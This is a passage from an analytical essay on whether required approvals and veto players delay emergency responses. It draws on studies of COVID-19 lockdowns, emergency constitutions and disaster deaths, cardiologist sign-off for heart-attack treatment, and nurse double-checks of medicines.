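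| Däubler | governing parties and second chambers | for cabinet bills, mainly coalition partners before the bill reached parliament |
| Cunningham | groups able to continue a war alone | the same groups |

Researchers can also count the veto players in the same government differently. Keefer's data give Malaysia seven checks because its ruling coalition contained many parties. MacIntyre counts the coalition as one veto player because a single party dominated it and the others depended on that party for campaign money. Keefer himself describes the coalition as monolithic, but the index follows fixed rules that leave no room for such judgements. These rules make the count easy to repeat and keep researchers from adjusting it after they have seen the outcome. MacIntyre's count is probably closer to how Malaysia worked, but it depends more on his reading of the country's politics.

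Errors of this kind can hide a real effect. Suppose each extra sign-off delays a measure by ten days, but only half the variation in an index of sign-offs reflects real differences in their number, and the rest is random error. A simple statistical comparison would then show a delay of about five days per sign-off. With data on only a few dozen crises, researchers might well conclude that there was no effect.

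The errors in the indices are probably not random, either, because governments that face many vetoes have more reason to look for a way around them. Däubler notes that Belgian cabinets, which could ask parliament for the power to settle certain matters themselves, were more likely to do so when veto players stood in their way. If a country with six constitutional veto players lets one minister act in an emergency, an index still gives it a six. A country with a single governing party may score one even if a measure needs signatures from the finance ministry, two agencies and a legal adviser. The indices omit these internal approvals, which resemble the Oakland clearances more closely than a vote in a second chamber does.

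To measure the effect of sign-offs, a researcher would need to know which approvals each measure required, when officials asked for them, when each approver replied and what the reply was. The researcher could then separate the time spent waiting for an answer from the time spent overcoming a refusal. Däubler's data come closest, giving the dates each bill entered parliament and became law, but not how long any one approver took.

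## Statistical studies of the pandemic and natural disasters

In early 2020, most governments faced the same virus within weeks of each other and chose from much the same list of measures, whereas banking crises, deficits and civil wars hit countries in different decades and for different reasons. Researchers at Oxford University recorded these choices daily. Their stringency index combines nine indicators, such as school closures and stay-at-home orders, into a score from 0 to 100. No other crisis has come as close to testing many governments under the same conditions, but conditions still differed because the virus reached some countries later than others and governments could watch what their neighbours did.

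### Imposing and lifting lockdowns

Jahn (2023), in *Politics and corona lockdown regulations in 35 highly advanced democracies*, divided the first wave into a phase when governments imposed lockdowns and a phase when they lifted them. Veto players had little influence in the first phase, but party ideology mattered a good deal, with left-wing governments acting faster and more strictly than right-leaning ones. Party differences faded in the second phase, and veto players had a strong influence. Jahn concludes that democracies set aside their usual checks under extreme pressure and restored them after infections had peaked.

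Veto player theory suggests another explanation. In March 2020 the status quo was almost no protection against a fast-spreading virus, and nearly every party wanted to change it. The win set was therefore large, and veto players may have kept their powers but had no wish to use them. By May the lockdown itself was the status quo, and parties disagreed about how far to relax it. Whether veto players then prolonged or shortened a lockdown would depend on whether it continued or expired by default, as with any emergency power. If this explanation is right, a country can keep its checks in place during the first days of an emergency and lose little time.

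In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer studied 26 European democracies, comparing the period from 25 March to 9 May 2020 with the later waves from late October 2020 to mid-May 2021. They measured possible obstacles with the Checks index of veto players, which Keefer had used for banking crises, and with the *fractionalisation* of the government and of the opposition. Fractionalisation is the chance that two randomly chosen members of parliament from the government, or two from the opposition, belong to different parties. It is 0 for a single-party government and about 0.5 for a coalition of two equal parties.

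Their model relates each day's stringency to the previous day's, so a small daily effect builds up. In the later waves, replacing a single-party government with a coalition of two equal parties lowers stringency by about 0.35 points on the first day. Because 96.4% of each day's stringency carries over to the next, the total effect approaches 0.35/(1 − 0.964), or about 10 points, reaching half of that after 19 days. The table gives the eventual effects that their estimates imply.

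| Change | First wave | Later waves |
|---|---|---|
| One more veto player on the Checks index | +2 points | −1 point (not significant) |
| Two equal governing parties instead of one | −3 points (not significant) | −10 points |
| Two equal opposition parties instead of one | −10 points | +7 points |

The 10-point effect of a divided government is large, since stringency in the later waves averaged 67 with a standard deviation of about 12. A divided opposition had the reverse effect, presumably because division made resistance harder to organise. The first-wave results for Checks and for the opposition are the opposite of what theory predicts, and Plümper and Neumayer think they may be due to chance.

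They offer two reasons why politics mattered more later. First, nobody knew in the spring which measures would work, so parties had little basis for preferring one package to another. Second, voters rallied behind whoever was in office. Belgium's minority government reached a deal with opposition parties, and in the Netherlands an opposition politician temporarily became health minister. By autumn, countries had tried different approaches, lockdowns had become less popular, and an opposition party could win support by objecting to them.

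The contrast between the waves is uncertain because the first-wave estimate for a divided government is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 9 points to an increase of about 3, so the effect in the first wave could have been nearly as large as the later one. The first wave covers only 46 days, and the political variables hardly changed over time, so the thousands of daily observations effectively provide a comparison of only 26 countries.

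The dates also limit what the study can show about delay. By 25 March most European governments had already closed schools and banned public events, so the first-wave results describe how strict governments were after they had acted. The later result is evidence of weak action rather than late action. Weak action was not always a mistake. Denmark and Norway had relatively liberal rules, yet their mortality was much lower than Sweden's, and Plümper and Neumayer cite evidence that reacting early mattered more than reacting strictly.

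The Checks index, which is meant to count effective veto players, predicted policy poorly in both periods. The division of parties within the government was a better predictor, much as it was for economic reforms in minimal winning cabinets.

### Were democracies slower to act?

Other researchers did measure speed, but they mostly compared types of regime, and none counted the approvals that a school closure or lockdown needed. Still, democracies generally have more courts, chambers and opposition parties that can object, so they should have been slower if such obstacles cause long delays.

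In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tracked the adoption of five measures between 15 January and 30 March 2020 by members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The more strongly democratic members adopted the measures later. Governments also tended to adopt a measure once nearby countries had done so, and the stronger democracies were more sensitive to their neighbours' choices. Four of the five measures spread to about 80% of OECD countries within two weeks in March, even though the epidemic was at different stages in different places. Such copying makes differences in institutions less visible in the adoption dates.

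Wehner and Hallerberg (2025), in *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, found the opposite in data on 188 countries, where democracies locked down faster than autocracies. They also found that it mattered little whether leaders were doctors, scientists, women or populists, except that countries with a doctor as health minister were less likely to lock down, perhaps because the minister's presence helped a hesitant leader put off the decision.

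A third analysis, of 186 countries, compared four types of regime, from liberal democracies to closed autocracies, and found almost no difference in how quickly they adopted eight kinds of restriction and three kinds of economic support. It used *event-history* methods, which estimate how likely a government that has not yet acted is to act on a given day. Unlike a simple average of the days until action, these methods can include governments that never acted. The researchers estimated 3,696 versions of their models and found no consistent pattern.

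The studies compared different countries, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Within the OECD, a weak democracy still has elections and a fairly capable state. In a sample of 188 countries, the alternative to democracy is often a dictatorship, where leaders may learn of bad news late. So democracies could be faster than autocracies on average while the strongest democracies were slower than somewhat weaker ones.

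The studies also measured action differently. Sebhatu and colleagues recorded a measure only when it applied to the whole country, so a federation whose regions closed their schools one by one would appear to have acted late. In *Disease and democracy*, a study of more than 130 countries, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2023) found that autocracies imposed more stringent lockdowns. This does not contradict Wehner and Hallerberg, because a government that acts late can still impose strict measures.

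The choice of start date can also change the result. Researchers who studied 125 countries found that non-democracies had stricter containment measures before their first case, but that democracies caught up within a week of their own first case. Democracies sometimes moved ahead in health measures such as testing and contact tracing.

Two imaginary countries show how much these choices matter. Country A, a federation, had its first case on 25 January 2020. Its regions closed their schools on 5 March, and the national government ordered a closure on 15 March. Country B, a centralised state, had its first case on 10 March and closed all its schools on 12 March.

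| What the researcher measures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Days from 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an emergency, to a nationwide order | 45 | 42 |
| Days from 30 January to a closure by any level of government | 35 | 42 |
| Days from the first case to a nationwide order | 50 | 2 |

Country B is slightly faster by the first measure, a week slower by the second and far faster by the third. All three figures are correct. The second measure is the most relevant to a family in Country A, because their children stayed at home from 5 March.

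Studies can also disagree because they use different control variables. In the simplest comparisons in the event-history analysis, authoritarian governments seemed slower to approve economic stimulus packages, but the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for income, population and region. Controls can also hide a real effect. Some of the models for restrictions controlled for how strict a country's measures had been the day before, which would hide part of the difference if one type of government was consistently faster. The researchers reached the same conclusion without this control, which makes their result more convincing.

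Together, these studies make it unlikely that democratic checks delayed the first response by many weeks. A delay of a few days is much harder to rule out and could still have done great harm. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week.

### When several governments can act

Only some of the parties involved in a pandemic have a veto. A region can slow a closure if the national government needs its consent, but it may speed one up if it can close its own schools. Studies that compare federal with unitary countries do not separate these two roles.

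Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues (2020), in *Constitutional and Institutional Structural Determinants of Policy Responsiveness to Protect Citizens*, model the second role. A citizen lives under m governments, for example a city, a state and a nation, and any of them can order protection. Each government misses a genuine warning with probability ε, independently of the others. The citizen goes unprotected only if all of them miss it, so the chance of protection is

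1 − εᵐ.

This is the same formula as for Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. If all m governments had to agree, the chance would be (1 − ε)ᵐ. Suppose that ε is 0.3, a new warning arrives every week, and a government that notices the danger stays convinced.

| Number of governments | Any one can act: protected in the first week | Any one can act: average time to protection | All must agree: protected in the first week | All must agree: average time to protection |
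|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.4 weeks | 70% | 1.4 weeks |
| 2 | 91% | 1.1 weeks | 49% | 1.8 weeks |
| 3 | 97% | 1.0 weeks | 34% | 2.0 weeks |

Going from one government to three therefore shortens the delay by nearly half a week under one rule and lengthens it by more than half a week under the other. A researcher who classes both arrangements as "decentralised" might find no effect.

Shvetsova and colleagues add that governments can learn from each other. A governor who missed the warning may act after seeing a neighbouring state close its schools. Their examples are Britain and the United States, whose leaders both played down the virus at first. British policy closely followed the prime minister's position, while American states and public agencies took strong measures despite the president's position.

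The model leaves out false alarms. If each government has a 10% chance of closing schools over a harmless outbreak, the chance that at least one of three does so is 27%. This is the unilateralist's curse again, although a regional mistake affects only one region. The model also assumes that any government that hears the warning will act. But a national government may prefer to leave an unpopular decision to the regions, or the regions to the national government, so governments that could act may wait for each other.

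*Institutional Origins of Protective COVID-19 Public Health Policy Responses* tests the idea with data on 64 countries from January to May 2020. Unlike Sebhatu and colleagues, it counts measures by governments at every level. It finds that democracies responded faster and more strongly, while federalism and decentralisation had a positive but less uniform effect. The counting method probably explains part of the disagreement, since it includes the states' measures in a federation's total.

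Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, studied COVID-19 cases and deaths in 80 countries in 2020. They expected federal countries to do worse because power-sharing creates many veto points and because regions may carry out national decisions poorly. Countries whose regions had more authority recorded more cases and deaths. They estimated that an extra 10 points on an index of regional authority was associated with about four times as many deaths. The number of parties in parliament made no significant difference.

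Shafi and Mallinson describe their death figures as deaths per thousand people, but the figures appear to be national totals in thousands. They give 351 for the United States, which as a rate would mean that more than a third of Americans died. Their models control for population density and age but not population size, and several of the largest countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, are federations. If a federation of 100 million people and a unitary state of 10 million have the same death rate, the federation will have ten times as many deaths. The reported effect of regional authority may therefore largely reflect population size, so it is weak evidence that vetoes increase deaths.

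### Laws that suspend vetoes

Many countries do not apply their normal approval rules in an emergency. According to *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022), nine out of ten modern constitutions have explicit emergency provisions, which specify who can declare an emergency, on what grounds, and what extra powers the government then has. Economists call these provisions a country's *emergency constitution*. They usually shift power from parliament and the courts to the executive and allow it to restrict civil rights. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared a state of emergency.

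Indices such as Checks leave out these temporary shifts in power. Kleider and Toubeau (2024), in *Evaluating Territorial Authority over Policy Responses to the Crisis*, tracked them in 13 democracies by coding month by month what regional governments were allowed to decide. In France, once the national emergency plan came into force in February 2020, regions could neither tighten nor loosen national measures. Across the 13 countries, authority moved strongly to the centre during the first wave, moved back in the summer and returned to the centre less strongly in the second wave. This fits Jahn's two phases and supports his view that countries suspended some of their checks.

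Where the constitution did not allow the national government to take over, governments relied on institutions for coordination, as Germany did with frequent meetings between the national and regional governments. Kleider and Toubeau also found that regions with strong powers were likely to obstruct the national government where the response had become a party-political issue.

Some emergency laws let the executive act first and seek parliament's approval later, so the need for approval doesn't delay the response. Spain's government can declare a state of alarm by decree for up to 15 days, but only the Congress of Deputies can extend it. Italy's government can issue a decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless parliament converts it into a statute within 60 days. Parliament keeps its veto in both cases because the measure expires if parliament does nothing.

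The earlier example of reviewers can show when such a rule is worthwhile. Action is warranted in 70% of cases, each reviewer passes 95% of warranted and 30% of unwarranted actions, and either error causes a loss of 100. Suppose now that the government acts once the first reviewer agrees, and that the second reviewer decides afterwards whether the action may continue. If the second reviewer stops a wrongful action, it has already done a fraction f of its full harm. If the second reviewer stops a warranted one, assume that its whole benefit is lost. With d as the loss from the delay that each review causes, the expected loss is

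6.8 + 2.7 + 6.3f + 0.63d.

The terms are warranted actions that someone blocks, unwarranted actions that both reviewers pass, the harm that wrongful actions do before the second reviewer stops them, and the delay that the first review causes.

| Rule | Each review costs 3 | Each review costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| Two reviewers before acting | 13.3 | 28.5 |
| Second review afterwards, f = 0.1 | 12.1 | 19.6 |
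| Second review afterwards, f = 0.5 | 14.6 | 22.2 |
| Second review afterwards, f = 1 | 17.7 | 25.3 |

Later approval works best when the government can quickly undo a mistake. A school closure that parliament ends after a few days may do a tenth of the harm of one that lasts for months. In that case, later approval is better than every other rule in both columns. If the action is irreversible, the second reviewer can only do harm by stopping warranted actions, so one reviewer is better.

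The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is as strict afterwards as beforehand. A parliament may find it awkward to reverse a measure already in force, particularly while the government's popularity is rising. But by then it will have learned something about the measure's effects that the first reviewer could not know.

### Deaths in natural disasters

Two of the economists who studied unconstitutional emergencies also examined natural disasters in 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They found that, for a given number of people affected, more died where the emergency constitution gave the executive greater advantages. If vetoes caused deaths in emergencies, fewer people should have died in those countries.

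Their index of emergency powers has six components, each scored from 0 to 1. Three describe how easy it is to declare an emergency:

- who can declare it
- whose consent is necessary
- which events justify it

The other three describe powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property or censoring the media. The economists included up to 1,511 country-years in which disasters affected at least one in a thousand inhabitants. They controlled for population, income, type of government, region and the previous year's deaths, among other factors.

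The powers a government gains in an emergency predicted deaths, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. The ease of declaring an emergency, the part of the index more relevant to required approvals, had no significant overall effect. Countries where a president needed parliament's consent did not lose noticeably more people than countries where the president could act alone. In earthquakes and floods, where hours matter most, the estimates suggest that more people died where declaring an emergency was easy.

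The two economists think that many governments use these powers for purposes other than saving lives. After a hurricane devastated the Dominican Republic around 1930, Rafael Trujillo declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and used the disaster to entrench a dictatorship that lasted for decades. In the data, larger disasters were associated with more regulation and spending, and with more repression where the executive stood to gain more power. Censorship can also hide where people need help, and a government that takes over property may hinder private relief.

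Causation could also run the other way, since a country that often suffers deadly earthquakes might give its government stronger powers in response. The economists checked whether countries with more people affected by disasters had more permissive emergency constitutions and found practically no correlation. This is evidence against the simplest version of reverse causation, although the check used the number of people affected by disasters, not how many of them died.

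A third factor could explain both the emergency powers and the deaths. States with weak administrations may have poor building codes and slow ambulances, and they may also have a history of coups that left them with powerful presidents. Controls for income and region account for only part of this. Emergency constitutions rarely change, so the estimates depend mainly on comparisons between countries, which may differ in many other ways. The number of people affected is also an imperfect measure of severity, because evacuating a large area may increase that number while reducing deaths.

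One result fits badly with the economists' explanation. If deaths rose because governments abused emergency powers, the link should be stronger where a government had actually declared an emergency. The researchers found no significant difference, though their estimate was imprecise. Governments may behave similarly whether or not they formally declare an emergency, but the same pattern would also be expected if the constitution merely reflected other weaknesses of the state. The study therefore gives little reason to think that greater emergency powers save lives, but it does not establish that they cause deaths.

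### Unlawful emergencies

A rule that requires approval can also fail because the government ignores it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, or about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency could be unlawful because the government had no right to declare it, broke the rules during it or prolonged it beyond the constitutional limit. Unlawful emergencies were more common in autocracies than in democracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

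The three economists also looked separately at 97 emergencies that governments had declared in response to domestic events. Those in countries with two legislative chambers were more likely to be unlawful than those in countries with one. A second chamber may give a government in a hurry more reason to break the rules. If so, requiring more approvals would reduce the number of lawful decisions without slowing decisions down. This is tentative, because there were only 97 cases. Emergencies were also more often unlawful where the constitution allowed them on more grounds, which impatience with strict rules does not easily explain.

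The pandemic changed the pattern for democracies. Bjørnskov and Voigt, who also carried out the study of disaster deaths, found in *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with a stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. The rule-of-law result is surprising, but a country with detailed rules and independent courts has more rules that a government can break, and observers can more easily establish a breach. The result for emergency provisions suggests that giving governments wider powers in advance does not reliably keep them within the law in an emergency.

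## Removing one approval in emergency heart-attack care

Many hospitals have removed the same sign-off from the same emergency procedure, and some recorded both the minutes saved and the false alarms. With these records, researchers can come closer to measuring how much delay one approver adds and how many mistakes one approval prevents, which the studies of governments could not do.

STEMI (ST-elevation myocardial infarction) is a kind of heart attack in which a clot usually blocks a coronary artery completely, and heart muscle keeps dying until blood flows again. Doctors recognise it by a pattern on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The preferred treatment is to thread a thin tube into the blocked artery and open the artery with a small balloon. This requires a specialised laboratory and a team of cardiologists, nurses and technicians, who are often at home at night. Guidelines set a target of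 about 90 minutes from the patient's arrival to the opening of the artery, an interval called *door-to-balloon time*.

An emergency physician usually sees the patient first, but in many hospitals that physician could not call in the team until a cardiologist agreed. The rule was meant to guard against false alarms, since other conditions can produce a similar ECG and a patient may then undergo an unnecessary invasive procedure. But by default, nobody set out for the hospital until the cardiologist answered.

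### How long the approval took

Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues surveyed 365 US hospitals in 2006 about 28 strategies for treating heart-attack patients faster. Six of the strategies were associated with significantly shorter door-to-balloon times after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

| Strategy | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|
| Team expected within 20 minutes of the call, instead of more than 30 | 19.3 |
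| Emergency department calls the team while the patient is still on the way | 15.4 |
| A senior cardiologist is always in the hospital | 14.6 |
| One call to an operator alerts the whole team | 13.8 |
| Staff get immediate feedback on their times | 8.6 |
| Emergency physician calls the team without a cardiologist's approval | 8.2 |

Removing the approval saved the fewest minutes of the six measures. Keeping a cardiologist in the building was associated with a larger saving, perhaps partly because an approver on site answers quickly. Making a single call instead of a chain of calls is similar to replacing serial approval with parallel approval. *Narrative review*, a 2025 survey of ways to shorten treatment times, also reports that hospitals do better when staff prepare the patient and the laboratory at the same time. However, Bradley and colleagues compared different hospitals, and those that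 trusted their emergency physicians may have been better organised in other ways.

Comparing patients at one hospital before and after a rule change avoids that problem. *Emergency department physician activation of the catheterization laboratory and immediate transfer* (2007) compared 60 patients treated before emergency physicians could activate the laboratory without further approval with 86 treated after. The median door-to-balloon time fell from 113.5 to 75.5 minutes, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 28% to 71%. The median fell by 19 minutes in regular hours and by 46 at other times. But the hospital also began using a team of three nurses to move patients to the laboratory immediately, so removing the approval cannot account for all 38 minutes saved.

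In *Door-to-balloon times are reduced in ST-elevation myocardial infarction by emergency physician activation* (2010), Willson, Mountain and colleagues separated the two parts. At their hospital in Perth, Australia, the emergency physician used to consult a cardiology registrar (a doctor training in the specialty), who consulted a senior cardiologist. In February 2009 the hospital let emergency physicians call the team themselves in clear cases, about two thirds of the total. It also introduced a single call, faster transfer and prompt feedback.

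| Median minutes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to calling the team | 28 | 15 |
| The same, office hours | 21 | 19 |
| The same, after hours | 41 | 15 |
| Calling the team to opening the artery | 66 | 53 |
| Arrival to opening the artery | 97 | 77 |

Only the first interval includes the approval, so the new rule can explain at most about 13 minutes of the improvement. Nearly all of that reduction came after hours, when a consultant is hardest to reach. During the day, when two cardiologists were close by, asking both had added about two minutes.

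Even 13 minutes may overstate how long the approval took. In the less clear cases, emergency physicians still had to consult a cardiologist, yet the time from arrival to the call also fell, from 57 to 43 minutes. With only about 70 such patients, this could be chance, or the single call and the feedback could have sped up every case. Given Bradley's figure of 8 minutes, a reasonable estimate is that the approval took about 10 minutes on average, and considerably more at night.

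According to *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, patients have an 89% chance of being treated within the 90-minute target if the hospital calls the treatment team within 20 minutes of their arrival, and a 28% chance if it takes longer. Part of this gap must come from differences between patients, because heart attacks that are hard to diagnose are often slow to treat for other reasons too.

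### False alarms with and without the cardiologist

In Perth, false alarms made up 12% of the patients sent to the laboratory before the change and 11% after it. This is the most direct evidence that the approval had prevented few mistakes, but the study included only 27 false alarms, too few to rule out a rise of several percentage points. The hospital also sent more patients after the change, about nine a month instead of six, so the number of false alarms may have grown even though their share did not. Willson and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become more willing to order the procedure, or that ambulances were bringing in more suspected cases.

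The McGill University Health Centre in Montreal made the opposite change. Until September 2021, either an emergency physician or a cardiologist there could call the team. The hospital then phased in a phone app that let only the cardiologist call it, after seeing the ECG and the patient's details. Gibson, Al Kindi and colleagues (2026) found in *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform* that false alarms fell from 10.2% to 7.0% of calls, which may be due to chance. The team's needless trips to the hospital fell from 8.7% to 4.4%, partly because cardiologists could call off a false alarm before anyone had left home.

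Treatment did not become slower in Montreal. Earlier work at the same hospital linked the app to shorter door-to-balloon times, probably because the cardiologist received the ECG at once instead of hearing it described by telephone. An added sign-off can therefore coincide with faster action if the organisation also improves how it reaches the approver. For the same reason, the study cannot separate the effect of the cardiologist's approval from that of the app.

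Removing another reviewer as well has a clearer downside. Gibson and colleagues cite a small study by Youngquist and colleagues in which 39% of calls were false alarms when the hospital acted on a computer's reading of the ambulance ECG, compared with 9% when an emergency physician decided. The first doctor's review seems to prevent many more mistakes than the second doctor's.

Most other studies report a rate without any comparison. BestBETs, a collection of evidence reviews for emergency medicine, covers four studies of calls by emergency physicians: Larson et al. (2007), Kontos et al. (2010), Nfor et al. (2012) and McCabe et al. (2012). A fifth study, *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova et al., 2025), examined 304 cases in Houston.

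| Study | Patients | What counted as a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larson | 1,335 | no *culprit artery*, meaning one whose blockage clearly caused the attack | 14% |
| Larson | the same | no culprit artery, and blood tests showed no heart damage | 9% |
| Nfor | 489 | no culprit artery | 11% |
| Kontos | 249 | not a confirmed STEMI | 24% |
| Kontos | the same | cardiologists saw the patient and did not suspect a heart attack | 5% |
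| McCabe | 411 | no culprit artery or, without an X-ray of the arteries, records that did not support the diagnosis | 36% |
| Cooper | 304 | no acute blockage that met set limits for blood flow or heart damage | 39% |

Differing definitions account for much of the spread. Kontos and colleagues confirmed a heart attack in 76% of their patients but classed only 5% of the calls as unnecessary, because they considered most of the rest reasonable on the evidence available at the time. McCabe's figure includes patients who never reached the laboratory. *Rate of False-Positive STEMI Diagnoses* (Koutnik-Fotopoulos, 2012) reports that cardiologists declined to treat 42 of them and that the researchers counted 38 of these as false alarms. The other four may have been real heart attacks that went without urgent treatment because a cardiologist declined the case. By contrast, a North Carolina registry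 of 3,973 calls classed a call as appropriate whenever the procedure took place, even if the arteries turned out to be clear, according to NEJM Clinician.

The false-alarm rate can vary with the definition used, even within one group of patients. In *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory*, Kim, Oh and colleagues applied several definitions to 117 calls at a hospital in Seoul. By the strictest definition, 5% were false alarms. When the only criterion was the absence of a culprit artery, 17.5% were. Patients also differ between hospitals. In Houston, for example, 17% had suffered a cardiac arrest, which can distort an ECG.

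A false alarm by these definitions is not always a mistake. Karpman's *Frequency of False Positive Cardiac Catheterizations in STEMI Patients* discusses the 14% of patients in Larson's registry who had no clear culprit artery. Many of them were seriously ill. HealthDay reports that 2.7% of this group died within 30 days, compared with 4.6% of those with a culprit artery.

The Seoul study also gives some idea of what the missing approval would have done. Two cardiologists who did not know how the patients had fared reviewed each patient's ECG and first clinical notes and said whether they would have gone ahead. Their answers can be compared with what doctors found in the 108 patients whose arteries they examined.

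| | Culprit artery found | No culprit artery |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists would have gone ahead | 92 | 8 |
| Cardiologists would have refused | 2 | 6 |

The approval would have prevented six unnecessary procedures, allowed eight others and refused two patients with a blocked artery. The second reviewer in this case lets through more than half of the first reviewer's false alarms, as might be expected when both look at the same ECG. Under the earlier formulas for the two kinds of error, the harm of refusing the two patients would outweigh the benefit of preventing the six procedures if wrongful inaction were more than three times as harmful as wrongful action. That ratio is only a rough guide because the numbers are so small, and it leaves out the delay for the other 92 patients.

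A hospital can also let the emergency physician act and give the cardiologist a veto afterwards, as some constitutions do with emergency decrees. Houston has such a rule, but the veto had little effect in practice. Cardiologists cancelled only 5 of the 304 calls, although 118 were false alarms, and one of those five patients was having a real heart attack. Cooper and colleagues note that cardiologists elsewhere have cancelled as many as 60% of calls.

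Cooper and colleagues also tested whether software could do the checking. A neural network that read the stored ECGs correctly identified 86 of the 118 false alarms, but it also classed 20 of the 186 real heart attacks as false alarms. Using it as a veto would add almost no waiting time but would wrongly block about one in nine real heart-attack cases, so the researchers recommend it only as an aid to the decision.

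Refusals are hard to study because most registries omit untreated patients. *Late Outcomes of Patients With Prehospital ST-Segment Elevation* (2022) cites earlier reports that patients were about as likely to die if the hospital did not call the team, or cancelled the call, as if they went to the laboratory. After adjustment for other risks, the patients who did not go were more likely to die. Cardiologists turn away some patients because they are already dying of something else, so these deaths do not show that the refusals were wrong.

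### Did the saved minutes save lives?

By the late 2000s, US hospitals had adopted many of these changes. Menees and colleagues (2013) examined whether patients had benefited, studying 96,738 patients at 515 hospitals, as the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) reports. The median door-to-balloon time fell from 83 to 67 minutes in three years. The risk-adjusted in-hospital death rate went from 5.0% to 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Menees and colleagues concluded that further cuts in door-to-balloon time may not reduce mortality, and that hospitals should pay more attention to the time before patients arrive.

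Cardiologists objected that the patients had changed, a concern Journal Watch (2013) reported on the day the study appeared. Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015) later tested it using data from 150,116 procedures in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention*. Between 2005 and 2011, the median door-to-balloon time fell from 86 to 63 minutes, adjusted in-hospital mortality rose from 4.7% to 5.3%, and the number of patients at these hospitals grew by 55%. Among individual patients, however, each 10-minute reduction in door-to-balloon time was associated with 8% lower odds of dying in hospital.

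Both results can be true at once. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, and faster treatment cuts their death rate from 5% to 4.5%, saving five lives. If the hospital also starts treating 550 sicker patients, of whom 7% die, its overall death rate still rises to 5.4%. The same pattern has since appeared in two other countries.

| | Change in median delay | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2012–2023 | from 73 to 46 minutes after arrival | from 8.8% to 10.1% in hospital |
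| Poland, 2006–2013 | from 268 to 230 minutes after first symptoms | from 7.1% to 10.8% within a year |

The German figures come from *Time to coronary angiography and revascularization in 575,247 patients with STEMI* (Stürzebecher, Laufs and colleagues, 2025), and the Polish ones from *Annual Trends in Total Ischemic Time and One-Year Fatalities*. In both countries, patients became riskier to treat, and those who waited less time for treatment were less likely to die.

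Menees's result is also compatible with a benefit. If Nallamothu's estimate is right, a cut of 16 minutes should lower a death rate of 5.0% to about 4.4%. If the 96,738 patients were spread evenly over the four years, chance alone could shift the difference between the first and last year by about 0.4 points in either direction. The observed fall of 0.3 points is therefore consistent with both no benefit and the fall of about 0.6 points expected from Nallamothu's estimate.

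However, the link between delay and death among individual patients may overstate the benefit of faster treatment. Willson and colleagues found that decisions took longest for older patients and those with other illnesses, unclear ECGs or a recent cardiac arrest. Many of these patients would be more likely to die however quickly a hospital treated them, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of this difference in risk.

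*Critical Time Intervals in Door-to-Balloon Time Linked to One-Year Mortality* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) examined the approval step itself in 732 patients at a hospital in Taiwan where a cardiologist still had to approve calling the team. The step from ECG to that call took a median of about 10 minutes. Its length had no significant link with death within a year, although a late ECG did. But only 59 patients died, and the estimate for the approval step is consistent with anything from a 10% fall to a 10% rise in the risk of death for every 10 minutes, a range that includes Nallamothu's figure.

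Outcomes other than death also matter. The American College of Cardiology replied to Menees that faster treatment preserves heart muscle and quality of life. The evidence on heart muscle damage from the hospitals that changed their rules is mixed. In the 2007 study, the average peak level of an enzyme released by damaged heart muscle fell by 42%, but in Perth it did not change.

If Nallamothu's estimate does measure the effect of speed, saving 8 to 13 minutes would prevent three to five deaths per 1,000 real heart attacks. If removing the approval also raised the share of false alarms from 7% to 10%, roughly the difference in Montreal, the hospital would have about 36 more false alarms per 1,000 real heart attacks, or 7 to 12 for each death prevented. Emergency procedures carry risks and tire the staff, but few doctors would refuse that trade-off. Kim and colleagues compare accepting these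 false alarms to the treatment of serious injuries, where most specialists accept some unnecessary alerts to avoid missing a patient who needs help.

### A second signature on medicines

Hospitals also require second approvals to catch errors in routine work. For many high-risk medicines, two nurses must check the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives it. If each nurse independently caught most mistakes, the second should catch most of those the first missed.

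The measured effect of a second check is much smaller. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (2018) cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If nothing else differed, the second nurse missed about 71% of the errors that the first nurse missed, and hospitals had to double-check nearly 1,200 medicines to prevent one error. The researchers doubted that this small effect mattered to patients.

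Later research has not settled whether even this effect is real. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, a review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, cites the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. When an Australian hospital let one nurse check medicines that had previously needed two, staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* notes that these numbers are too low to show whether the change was safe. *Tackling medication errors*, another 2025 review, calls the overall benefit of double-checking uncertain.

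A rule requiring two checks does not ensure that two people check. Most of the studies Koyama and colleagues reviewed did not establish whether nurses had worked independently. In a simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the item checked most often.

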